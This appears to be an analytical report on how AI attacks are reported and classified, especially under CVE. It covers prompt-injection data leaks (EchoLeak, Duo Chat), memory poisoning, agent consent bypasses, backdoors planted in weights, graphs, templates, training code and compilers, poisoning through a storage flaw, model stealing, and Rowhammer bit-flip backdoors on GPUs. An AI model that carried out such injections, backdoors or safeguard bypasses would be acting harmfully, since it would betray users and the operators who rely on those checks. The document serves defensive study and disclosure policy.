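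The attack got past several defences. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email because its wording resembled a request to a person. A filter for external links did not detect one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request.

The classifier's miss should not count as a vulnerability by itself under the clause on imperfect detection (4.1.6). The gaps in the link filter and the list of approved addresses are specific mistakes in ordinary software. Microsoft could have fixed either one without the other, which is an argument for two identifiers, but it assigned one to the whole chain.

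*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found more problems in May, and took five months in all to resolve the flaw. The company says it updated its products and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and that style of link from outside content. They also mention, only second-hand, new options for keeping outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These changes make it harder for injected text to send data out, but they don't improve the model's ability to distinguish requests from quoted text.

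According to Microsoft, some defences, such as a classifier or a warning in the prompt, only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Others, such as refusing to display certain links, always block a particular attack, whatever the model does. The company prefers the second type where possible and designs its products assuming that some injections will get through.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows how poorly the CVE record fits this prompt-injection flaw. It gives the affected version as a dash and has the tag for products that exist only as a hosted service, so a scanner has no version number to compare. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 and the NVD scored it at 7.5, because the NVD counted only the loss of confidentiality, while Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity. The record classifies the flaw under CWE-74, a general entry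 for injection, instead of CWE-1427. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has an earlier classification, CWE-77, for command injection. Anyone who counts prompt-injection flaws by looking up CWE-1427 will therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. That seems right only for attacks that don't require the victim to click anything, because joaxcar had extracted private data from Duo Chat ten months before Aim Security discovered EchoLeak. Both were demonstrations, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail. The tool sent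 the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not detect the leak. OpenAI fixed the problem within about two months of the report.

In August 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-78379 for a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools that developers give to AI agents. One of the tools runs Python code, but first asks a person for consent. A crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through a second one, which passed along a setting that turned off the consent request. The attacker could then run any code on the agent's computer. Amazon tells users to install version 0.8.5. The record doesn't describe the code change, but the mistake was in how one tool passed settings to another, which programmers can fix without changing any model.

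MoviePilot, a program for managing films, had a weaker safeguard, and the flaw received CVE-2026-77931 in October. Its agent needed confirmation before running a dangerous command, but the model itself filled in the confirmation setting. Injected text on a web page could therefore tell the model to run a command and confirm it. A consent step is a security boundary only if something other than the model enforces it. The CVE record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and doesn't list a fixed version.

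### Injected text that stays behind

The attacks on Duo Chat and Copilot end when the conversation does. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, a single injection can also influence its answers in later ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies have put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

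The attack arrives as input, like other prompt injections, but it alters stored data and its effect resembles data poisoning. Microsoft calls it "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't need retraining. Users can delete the false memory if they think to look for it. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour. But blocking new injections wouldn't by itself remove false memories left by earlier ones.

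### Backdoors outside the weights

The white-square backdoor was a weight, *w* = −2.5. An attacker can produce the same behaviour by changing something else, and the repair depends on what they changed.

An attacker could add a step to the classifier's computation graph, its graph of operations, that sets the score to −5 whenever *c* is above 0.9. The weights would still be 5 and −3, with *w* = 0. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built backdoors into the structure of image classifiers and found that they survived retraining from scratch. By contrast, retraining on clean data is the most reliable way to remove a backdoor in the weights. HiddenLayer later showed, with a method called ShadowLogic, that an attacker can add such a backdoor to a finished model by editing its stored graph.

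A model's graph is both code and data. The loader reads it as data, so a check for malicious Python finds nothing, but the graph specifies the operations the computer runs, including some that run only when a condition is met. A graph is also easier to repair than weights. An engineer who finds the extra step can delete it, and the classifier then works correctly without retraining.

In 2025, the AI security company Pillar Security described how a tampered chat template could add hidden instructions to the prompt when a user's message met some condition. The model then follows those instructions, even though its weights are unaltered. This amounts to prompt injection from inside the model file, so the attacker doesn't need to send a hostile letter or email. Because the template is a small program, the altered part is code, but it does its damage by producing text. Restoring the original developer's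 template removes the backdoor.

Before version 0.2.72, the library llama-cpp-python ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the user's computer. This flaw received CVE-2024-34359. A sandboxed template can still add a sentence to the prompt, but the library has nothing to fix in that case, because templates are meant to add text to the prompt. If somebody tampered with a respected model's template, a CNA could assign an identifier to the model under the clause on maliciously modified products (4.1.8), but it wouldn't have to.

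*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that alters the loss calculation in a model's training code. The altered code makes poisoned examples during training from whatever data the developer is using, so the attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model. At the clinic's supplier, such code could make a temporary copy of each sick patient's X-ray, whiten the corner of the copy and train the model to label it "healthy". The stored images would stay unchanged and still match their checksums.

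The attacker changes only code, but the change puts a backdoor in the model's weights, so the developer has to repair both. Removing the malicious lines protects future models, but the existing one keeps its backdoor until someone retrains it. If the lines came from a tampered release of a popular training library, the case would closely resemble XZ Utils, and the release could get a CVE identifier in the same way. The CVE record would list the affected versions of the library, but not the models trained with them.

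Before running a model, developers often use a compiler to translate its calculations into efficient instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this translation. Inspecting the training data, the weights or the original graph won't reveal the backdoor, because it is added later. The backdoor is code, and recompiling the same model with a clean compiler removes it.

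*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that exists only when a model's weights, which are data, are combined with a compiler, which is code. Compiling a model slightly changes its arithmetic, because computers round numbers and the order of calculations affects the result. The researchers used unmodified compilers and prepared models that behaved normally before compilation, but in which these tiny differences switched on a backdoor afterwards.

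It's hard to say which product such an identifier should name. The compiler's makers could argue that small rounding differences are normal and documented. The model was built to exploit these differences, but it passes every test before compilation. The CVE rules require a weakness in a product, and the better candidate is probably the model, since a benign model compiled the same way would have no attacker-chosen trigger. Testing the compiled version, which is the one people use, would at least give defenders a chance of noticing the trigger.

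### From a flaw in a data store to a poisoned model

An ordinary software flaw can also give an attacker write access to training data. Suppose the clinic's supplier keeps its X-rays in FilmShelf, an invented program for storing medical images. Read-only accounts should only be able to view images, but a missing check lets them add images too. A contractor uses such an account to add the ten mislabelled X-rays with white corners. The supplier then trains version 2.0 of its classifier, which learns *w* = −2.5, and the clinic installs it.

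When somebody reports the missing check, FilmShelf clearly qualifies for a CVE identifier. It has a weakness, it breaks an explicit policy on what read-only accounts may do, and its maker can correct it. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account seriously damage integrity over a network, and does nothing else, scores 6.5, which counts as medium. But it takes several more steps to protect the clinic's patients:

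| Latest step | Flaw in the supplier's FilmShelf | Ten poisoned images | *w* in the clinic's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic installs classifier 2.0 | Open | In the store | −2.5 |
| Supplier installs FilmShelf's fix | Closed | In the store | −2.5 |
| Supplier deletes the images | Closed | Gone | −2.5 |
| Supplier retrains and releases classifier 2.1 | Closed | Gone | −2.5 |
| Clinic installs classifier 2.1 | Closed | Gone | 0 |

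A scanner at the supplier would stop raising alerts after the step in the second row, even though three steps remain. The clinic doesn't use FilmShelf, so a scanner there would never have raised an alert. The supplier also has to delete the images before retraining, or version 2.1 will have the same backdoor as version 2.0.

The CVE rule on counting flaws (4.1.9) supports treating the classifier as a separate problem, because correcting FilmShelf and retraining the classifier are independent fixes. A CNA could consider a second identifier for classifier 2.0 if it accepts that poisoned training data can make a model a maliciously modified product. Without a second identifier, the supplier has to warn its customers some other way.

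The FilmShelf identifier can still help people find the damage. If the record lists the first affected version, the supplier can work out when the store became exposed, check its logs for images added by read-only accounts, and retrain every model that used data from that period. The supplier can do this only if it has kept the logs and knows which images went into which model. Otherwise, it must either retrain on data it can no longer fully trust or start again from an old backup.

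The severity score covers only the loss of integrity in the store, because FilmShelf's maker can't know whether a customer uses the images to train a diagnostic model or to illustrate a textbook. The supplier has to judge any further effects for itself.

### Copying a model's file and copying its answers

Bieringer and colleagues define model stealing as copying a model without its owner's consent, which covers taking the model's file and reconstructing the model from its answers. An attacker may also be able to recover a model from signals its hardware leaks.

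Stealing a model by copying its file is ordinary data theft. For example, CVE-2023-1177 covers a flaw in MLflow before version 2.2.1 that let an outsider read files on the server, which could include stored models. A CVE identifier suits such a flaw well, whatever the stolen file contains. Installing the fix prevents further theft through the flaw, but the attacker keeps any model already copied.

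If the software displays the score, three queries are enough to reconstruct the clinic's simplified classifier. An image with *a* = 0 and *c* = 0 gives −3. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0 the score is 2, so the weight on cloudiness must be 5. With *a* = 0 and *c* = 1 the backdoored model gives −5.5, so *w* must be −2.5. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked real services in the same way, solving equations to recover the numbers in simple models.

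Showing only "pneumonia" or "healthy" makes this harder, but the thief can still find the cloudiness at which the answer changes by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Ten queries using images with black corners find it to within about 0.001 of the true value, 0.6. The thief can't tell whether the original calculation was 5*a* − 3 or 10*a* − 6, but both give the same diagnosis for every black-cornered image.

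A stolen copy of the model file includes the backdoor, but a copy reconstructed from black-cornered images doesn't, because the thief never learned what the original does with a white corner. Reconstructing a large model usually gives only an approximation or a part of it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting what their interfaces reveal.

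Reconstructing a model through queries is harder to classify as exploiting a vulnerability, because each query may come from a paying customer and the service exists to answer queries. The Proofpoint flaw received a CVE identifier because the product exposed its classifier's scores. If the clinic's software displayed only the diagnosis, there would be no mistake left to report. Limiting the number of queries would slow a persistent attacker but not prevent the reconstruction.

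### Sorting by route, altered part or effect

The original four questions give these answers for the mixed cases:

| Case | Route | Part altered | Property lost | What an identifier could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email | Input | Nothing stored | Confidentiality | The hosted product |
| False memory | Input | The assistant's notes | Integrity | The product, if it saves notes without the user's consent |
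| Tampered template | Model file | Template | Integrity | Perhaps the tampered release |
| FilmShelf | Flaw in the data store | Training data, then weights | Integrity | FilmShelf, and perhaps the classifier |
| Copied file | Flaw in the server | Nothing | Confidentiality | The server software |
| Copied answers | Input | Nothing | Confidentiality | The product, if it reveals too much |

The effect of an attack is a poor guide to how to fix it. Grouping cases by effect puts the Copilot leak with both thefts, although blocking images in Copilot's answers would not protect a model file. Effect is more useful for deciding how urgent a case is, but the NVD and Microsoft disagreed about how urgent the Copilot leak was.

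The altered part determines what needs to be cleaned up. In the FilmShelf case, the images and the weights both need cleaning up, but an administrator who looked only at the route would stop after installing FilmShelf's fix. Asking which part was altered doesn't help when nothing stored has changed, as in the Copilot attack.

An attack's route comes closest to predicting whether it gets a CVE identifier, because the route identifies the component that let the attacker in. It works well as a predictor when that component is ordinary software, such as FilmShelf or the MLflow server. It works less well when the route is an input, as in prompt injection, theft by queries and the visa applicant's crafted X-ray. Whether those cases get an identifier usually depends on whether the surrounding product gave the attacker something it should have withheld, such as a private issue, a command line or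 a classifier's scores. The crafted X-ray produces only a wrong answer, so it is the hardest of these cases to fit into the CVE system.

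## Hardware faults and leaks that affect a model

The clinic's fourth compromise was a changed model weight in the server's memory. Another program on the same machine can cause such a change, and the shared hardware can also let it read the data the model is processing.

### How reading memory can change it

Servers and graphics cards keep most of their working data in DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell. The cells leak charge, so the memory refreshes them many times a second. Reading a cell activates its whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. This effect, called Rowhammer, can flip a bit that belongs to somebody else, even though the program reads only memory it is allowed to read.

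The damage depends on which bit flips. In 16-bit floating point, a common format for weights, a number has a sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a number *f*. Its value is normally

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

For the weight 0.5, *s* and *f* are 0 and *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight only to about 0.5005.

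Most weights in a model are between −2 and 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0. If that bit flips to 1, the model multiplies the weight's input by an enormous number, and the result far outweighs what the other weights contribute.

### Attacks on graphics cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They hammered four of the card's 192 or more memory banks and flipped eight bits. The memory's defence, Target Row Refresh (TRR), tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On this card it could apparently track only 16 rows per bank, so the researchers got past it by hammering 17 or more.

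In this scenario, the attacker shares the card with other users and runs programs without special privileges. They first hammer their own memory to find a weak bit, then free the block that contains it. The memory manager gives that block to the next program that requests memory, which is the victim's model.

The researchers tried this on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, moving each model in memory between attempts so that a different weight landed on the weak bit. Two of the four flips they tested hit the highest exponent bit. With those flips, the most damaging of 50 attempts cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible labels. Eight attempts were enough on average. The other two flips hit fraction bits and had almost no effect on accuracy.

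Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stops this attack by storing extra check bits, which let the hardware correct a single flipped bit. Turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identified two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

GPUBreach targets page tables, the lists that determine which parts of memory each program can use. An attacker who flips a bit in their own page table can gain access to all the GPU's memory. The researchers used this to copy a language model's weights and another program's encryption keys, and finally to take control of the whole computer. They also altered one instruction in the GPU's copy of NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the weights in memory with those on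 disk would not reveal this change, because the weights are still correct.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that it isn't enough. Earlier GPU attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows that distract TRR. GPUThor activates the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys, and times this to fall between TRR's interventions. The paper compares the number of flips on the same type of card with those from earlier attacks, including two others called GeForge and GDDRHammer:

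| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Demonstrated with ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the computer |

ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, so the hardware mistakenly flips a fourth bit and continues with wrong data. With ECC on, GPUThor caused one such silent error and 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. Programs could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them, which was long enough for the attacker to take over a computer that didn't restrict the GPU's access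 to its main memory.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works with ECC on in all four types of card tested, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. They found no bit flips on the cards they tested that use HBM, the type of memory in most large AI servers.

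Many models store their weights as 8-bit integers, which limits how much one flipped bit can change a weight. But they usually keep a few numbers, such as the constants added at each layer, in a more precise format. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on those numbers. In one image classifier, flipping a random bit among them typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flipping one among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. The attacker has to know the model's structure but doesn't need the model file or any test data.

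### Flips that plant a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor has to choose which bits to flip much more carefully. In the clinic's simplified classifier, the untampered weight on the corner's brightness is *w* = 0, which 16-bit floating point stores as sixteen zeros. Flipping the sign bit and the highest exponent bit changes *w* to −2. Flipping the second-highest fraction bit as well makes it −2.5, the same value the model learned from the ten poisoned X-rays.

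*TBT* (2019) introduced backdoors made by flipping bits after a model's release. Its method needed 84 flips in a small image classifier and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such attack carried out from start to finish on real hardware. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, a method that reduced the number of chosen flips to one.

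In practice, an attacker who hammers a memory row to flip one chosen bit rarely flips only that bit. Other weak cells flip too, and their pattern differs from chip to chip. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules, the kind used in ordinary computers. The unintended flips cut one classifier's accuracy from 93% to between 53% and 75%, a drop that would make the backdoor easy to notice.

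ROBBIN accounts for the unintended flips. The attacker first maps a memory module's weak cells, then searches for memory locations where the combined flips produce the backdoor without ruining the model. On all three modules, about 90% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%.

The flips contributed less to the attack than that figure suggests. The trigger was a specially calculated patch covering about a tenth of the image. In one of the classifiers, the patch alone produced the attacker's label 49% or 62% of the time, depending on the number format, so part of the attack was ordinary evasion.

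The attacker also needs to know the model's exact weights, run a program on the same machine for long enough to map its memory, and control where the operating system puts the model. Anyone can get the weights of a public model like the clinic's, but the other conditions are harder to meet. *Deep TROJ* (2024) argues that attacks of this type are still more practical than those that require access to the place where a model was trained. That comparison leaves out the poisoning of public web pages, which requires access to neither the training computers nor the victim's server.

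### A flipped weight and a poisoned one

Once the three flips have changed *w* to −2.5, the clinic's server holds the same bits in memory as a server running the poisoned model. Both servers give the same diagnosis for every X-ray, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them, but their model files on disk differ.

| | Poisoned weight | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|
| When it changes | During training | While the server is running |
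| Value of *w* in the file | −2.5 | 0 |
| Who gets wrong answers | Everyone who uses that version | Users of one server |
| Effect of reloading the file | The backdoor returns | *w* goes back to 0 |
| Lasting repair | Retrain without the poisoned images | Stop the attacker from hammering that memory again |

Reloading the model also destroys the evidence. Roy and colleagues point out that an inspector who loads a fresh copy to look for a backdoor won't find one. The clinic should therefore compare the weights in memory with those in the model file before restarting the server.

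Reloading won't help if the server has saved the altered weights. Some services keep training a model on the data they receive and save the result, so a flipped bit could end up in the file and in every later version. The owner would then need a copy from before the attack.

### Leftover memory and side channels

Hardware can also reveal data without changing it. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Programs running on these GPUs keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. The affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so an attacker's program could read whatever the previous one had left there.

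The researchers used this to eavesdrop on a chatbot that ran a language model with 7 billion weights on an AMD graphics card. A second program, with no access to the first, repeatedly copied the leftover data. It collected about 181 megabytes for each question, including the inputs to the model's last layer. Because the model was public, the researchers could compute that layer themselves and reconstruct the answer as the user received it. The attack compromises the user's confidentiality but doesn't change the model or its answers.

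Clearing the memory between programs prevents the leak. The manufacturers could do this for some products through driver or firmware updates, and Apple had already fixed its newest processors. AMD planned a mode that an administrator would have to turn on.

A side channel reveals information through how a computer does its work, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it draws. Each kind of layer in a model takes a characteristic time to run. In the attack on 8-bit models, the attacker records the sequence and timing of operations and compares them with recordings of known models to work out the model's structure. The attacker then knows which numbers to target with Rowhammer, so a leak that seems harmless by itself can make a fault attack possible.

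Recovering weights is harder, but researchers have done it on small devices. In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues placed a probe near a microcontroller running a small neural network and measured its electromagnetic emissions. When a chip multiplies an input by a weight, its emissions depend partly on the bits of the result. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the emissions would vary from one input to the next, and keep the guess that best matches the measurements. Repeating this for each weight reveals the whole model. The same attack would be far more difficult on a large GPU, with millions of weights to recover and many calculations running at once.

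### Which findings received identifiers

Under the CVE rule on physical attacks (4.1.4), Batina's probe would qualify only if the chip's maker had promised protection against it. Rowhammer and LeftoverLocals require no physical access. Both let one user's program reach another user's data, which violates at least an implicit security policy on any shared machine.

| Finding | Identifier or notice | Who could repair it |
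|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | CVE-2023-4969 | GPU makers, through drivers, firmware or new chips |
| Ways around TRR in DDR4 memory | CVE-2020-10255 and CVE-2021-42114 | Memory makers, in new chips |
| GPUHammer | Notices from NVIDIA and AMD, no known identifier | GPU and memory makers; owners can turn ECC on |
| GPUBreach | No known identifier | NVIDIA, for the driver flaw; owners can turn ECC on |
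| GPUThor | NVIDIA notice, no identifier as of August 2026 | GPU and memory makers, in new hardware |
| OneFlip and ROBBIN | No known identifiers | Memory makers; a server's owner can reload the model |
| Timing that reveals a model's structure | No known identifier | Server operators, by keeping strangers off the same machine |

LeftoverLocals has the strongest case for an identifier because its cause and fix are both specific. But today a CNA might assign it several identifiers instead of one, because CVE-2023-4969 covers GPUs from different companies, which may not share the vulnerable code.

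Rowhammer attacks do not consistently receive CVE identifiers. The two DDR4 identifiers cover attacks on the memory of ordinary computers, yet OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members in August that GPUThor had no CVE identifier. NVIDIA addresses the problem in a security notice instead. The first version, NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025), calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue". AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) lists AMD products with the same type of memory and names ECC as protection, although the researchers had tested only NVIDIA cards.

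NVIDIA has a reasonable argument for issuing a notice, because two cards of the same model can differ in how easily their bits flip, so a list of affected products would be partly guesswork. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's advice that the risk varies with the "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". But a CVE record can give a product's status as "unknown", and the researchers have named four types of card on which bits flip. DDR4 memory received identifiers despite the same uncertainty.

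The clause on imperfect defences (4.1.6) is a better objection, but it covers only the bypass of a defence. TRR and ECC reduce the risk of flipped bits without ruling them out, so getting past them shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. The memory still lets one customer change another's data, though, and that was a weakness before anyone added a defence.

GPUBreach also depends on a flaw much more like an ordinary software bug. To take over the computer, it corrupts data that NVIDIA's driver trusts, which makes the driver write outside its own memory. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* says the researchers confirmed this flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. NVIDIA could fix the driver without changing any memory chips, so under the rule on counting flaws (4.1.9) the driver flaw should have its own identifier. NVIDIA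 told the researchers it might update its Rowhammer notice.

OneFlip and ROBBIN don't need separate identifiers because they are ways to exploit flipped bits, not new flaws in memory. An identifier for each model they could damage would be even less useful, since the same model is safe from them on a machine whose memory isn't prone to bit flips.

A driver update alone doesn't fully protect an affected card against GPUThor. Stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated would be lasting repairs, but both require new hardware. Until then, OSG passes on NVIDIA's advice to turn ECC on, restrict the GPU's access to the computer's main memory, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, and review who shares each card. Roy and colleagues suggest keeping models out of memory pages with known weak cells, but such pages made up 7% to 61% of all pages on their three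 modules.

A clinic that relies on CVE identifiers alone receives none of this advice. Its scanner could warn about LeftoverLocals, which exposes data, but not about GPUThor, which has no CVE identifier and can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

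## How attacks on models are reported and handled outside CVE

Most of the AI problems that reach the CVE list are ordinary software flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 1.57% as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those (1.05% of the total) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, which includes the software that loads and runs models. The other 0.52%, or about 670 records, concerned what Maugeri calls adversarial AI, meaning attacks on models, such as evasion and poisoning.

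Maugeri used a team of AI agents to sort the records. One agent proposes a category for each record ("Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" or "Adversarial AI"), and another criticises the proposal. The system then matches each "Adversarial AI" record to a type of attack in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

An automated classifier can easily miscount such a rare category. About 126,000 of the records were unrelated to AI. If the agents mistook one in 500 of those for adversarial AI, that would add about 250 false cases, more than a third of the total they found. The agents can also miss real cases, because CVE descriptions are short and often vague. Maugeri recommends using more capable models and giving the agents the full security advisories and the related weakness entries.

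The counts for particular attacks are even less certain. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) points out that NIST's taxonomy has three codes for model poisoning, because NIST sorts attacks first by the kind of AI system and then by the attacker's goal. So a category can look empty because the agents chose a neighbouring code.

Even a perfect count of CVE identifiers would include only what CNAs decided to publish, so it wouldn't measure how often people attack models. The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVE identifiers from 50 vendors and has found evidence that 4.2% of them have been exploited. Expel sells security monitoring, so it has little reason to play down the danger, but its figure also leaves out attacks on models that never got an identifier.

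### Whether AI needs its own reporting system

*Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer and colleagues, argues that attacks on AI models differ from ordinary software flaws in ways that affect how they should be reported and handled. Most models are vulnerable to most attacks, so a report about one model may apply to thousands of others. Every query gives an attacker another chance, so incidents could be far more frequent than in conventional software. Reliable defences often don't exist. And when a model misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in its data, its weights or its code, especially if the product combines several models.

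One proposal is to make reports much more detailed than a CVE record. A report would include the model's exact version, its intended and actual use, the origin of its data, weights and code, the defences in place, and the access the attacker needed. Computers should be able to read and check most of this, since people couldn't keep up with the expected number of reports.

The researchers propose that an independent body collect the reports and keep sensitive details private. They oppose giving this role to a national agency, and note that US government funding for running the CVE Program nearly ran out in April 2025. They also oppose giving it to insurers. A company that didn't want to expose its own model could publish the flaw in a substitute model, once the body had confirmed that the substitute behaved the same way.

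Substitutes would suit researchers studying the attack but would be of little use to the clinic, which needs to know whether the classifier on its own server is affected.

The same group turned part of this plan into a reporting form, described in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. The form separates vulnerabilities from incidents, because one backdoor can cause many wrong diagnoses and a wrong diagnosis can have several causes. Three of the researchers filled in the form for the same five incidents, and their agreement averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels). Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was only about 0.55. Some of the experts they consulted found the form bureaucratic and said it included questions that a reporter wouldn't be able to answer or a company wouldn't want to.

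The opposing view is that existing disclosure can simply be extended. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe this view as focused on outcomes, so that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. CISA has also suggested tracking flaws in AI models with something like the CVE system, according to StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, which calls this "a pretty bad recommendation". StackAware objects that CVE identifiers already create too much noise and that AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

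The second objection is weak because the clinic's classifier always gives the same X-ray the same score, and someone reporting an attack on a chatbot can state its success rate, as joaxcar did for GitLab's assistant.

Bieringer's point about frequency doesn't support a separate list of vulnerabilities either, because a flaw in a website needs only one identifier even if attackers send the site a million malicious requests. Frequency and difficult attribution are much better reasons for separate incident reports, which can describe what happened before anybody knows the cause. The harder problem for vulnerability records is that they can't list safe versions when nearly every model is affected, and a new database would have the same problem.

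### What AI suppliers accept

Someone who finds a flaw today usually reports it to the vendor first. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner, and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address.

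Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did best, with about half mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking one. These platforms often load and store models, so someone who finds a loading flaw in one may only be able to report it to a CNA of last resort. Piao and colleagues suggest that such products are harder for outsiders to reach than a public chatbot, which may explain the neglect.

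The policies that mention AI differ on what they accept:

| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through queries | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Evasion attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
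| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

Only seven of 264 vendors mentioned data poisoning, and six of those accepted reports of it. Someone who found the white-square backdoor would therefore nearly always have to guess whether the vendor wanted to hear about it.

Eight vendors excluded problems because they wanted proof of more impact on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five excluded results that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two, including OpenAI, said that some problems couldn't be patched. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Most of these reasons don't apply to a backdoor planted in a classifier, since it is reproducible, harms other people and goes away with retraining, but they might apply to an accidental error in the same classifier.

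Of the 33 bounty programmes that published their prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, which fits the view that AI needs no special treatment. Nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. Among AI policies, 67% included a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention AI.

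A policy shows what a company has promised to consider, but not how it handles the reports it receives. The policies also leave out much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues linked 320 publicly recorded AI incidents to the vendors and found that most concerned unsafe or offensive content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical attacks.

### Catalogues and incident databases

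Bug bounties leave most reports private, so defenders also need public sources. The best known for AI is MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning training data. According to a table in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, ATLAS had 31 case studies in July 2026. A security team can use ATLAS to plan tests or describe an attack in standard terms, but not to look up whether a specific version of a classifier contains a backdoor.

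CWE's AI entries, such as CWE-1039 and CWE-1427, are just as general. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines attacks and defences so that researchers can use the same terms, but it doesn't list affected products.

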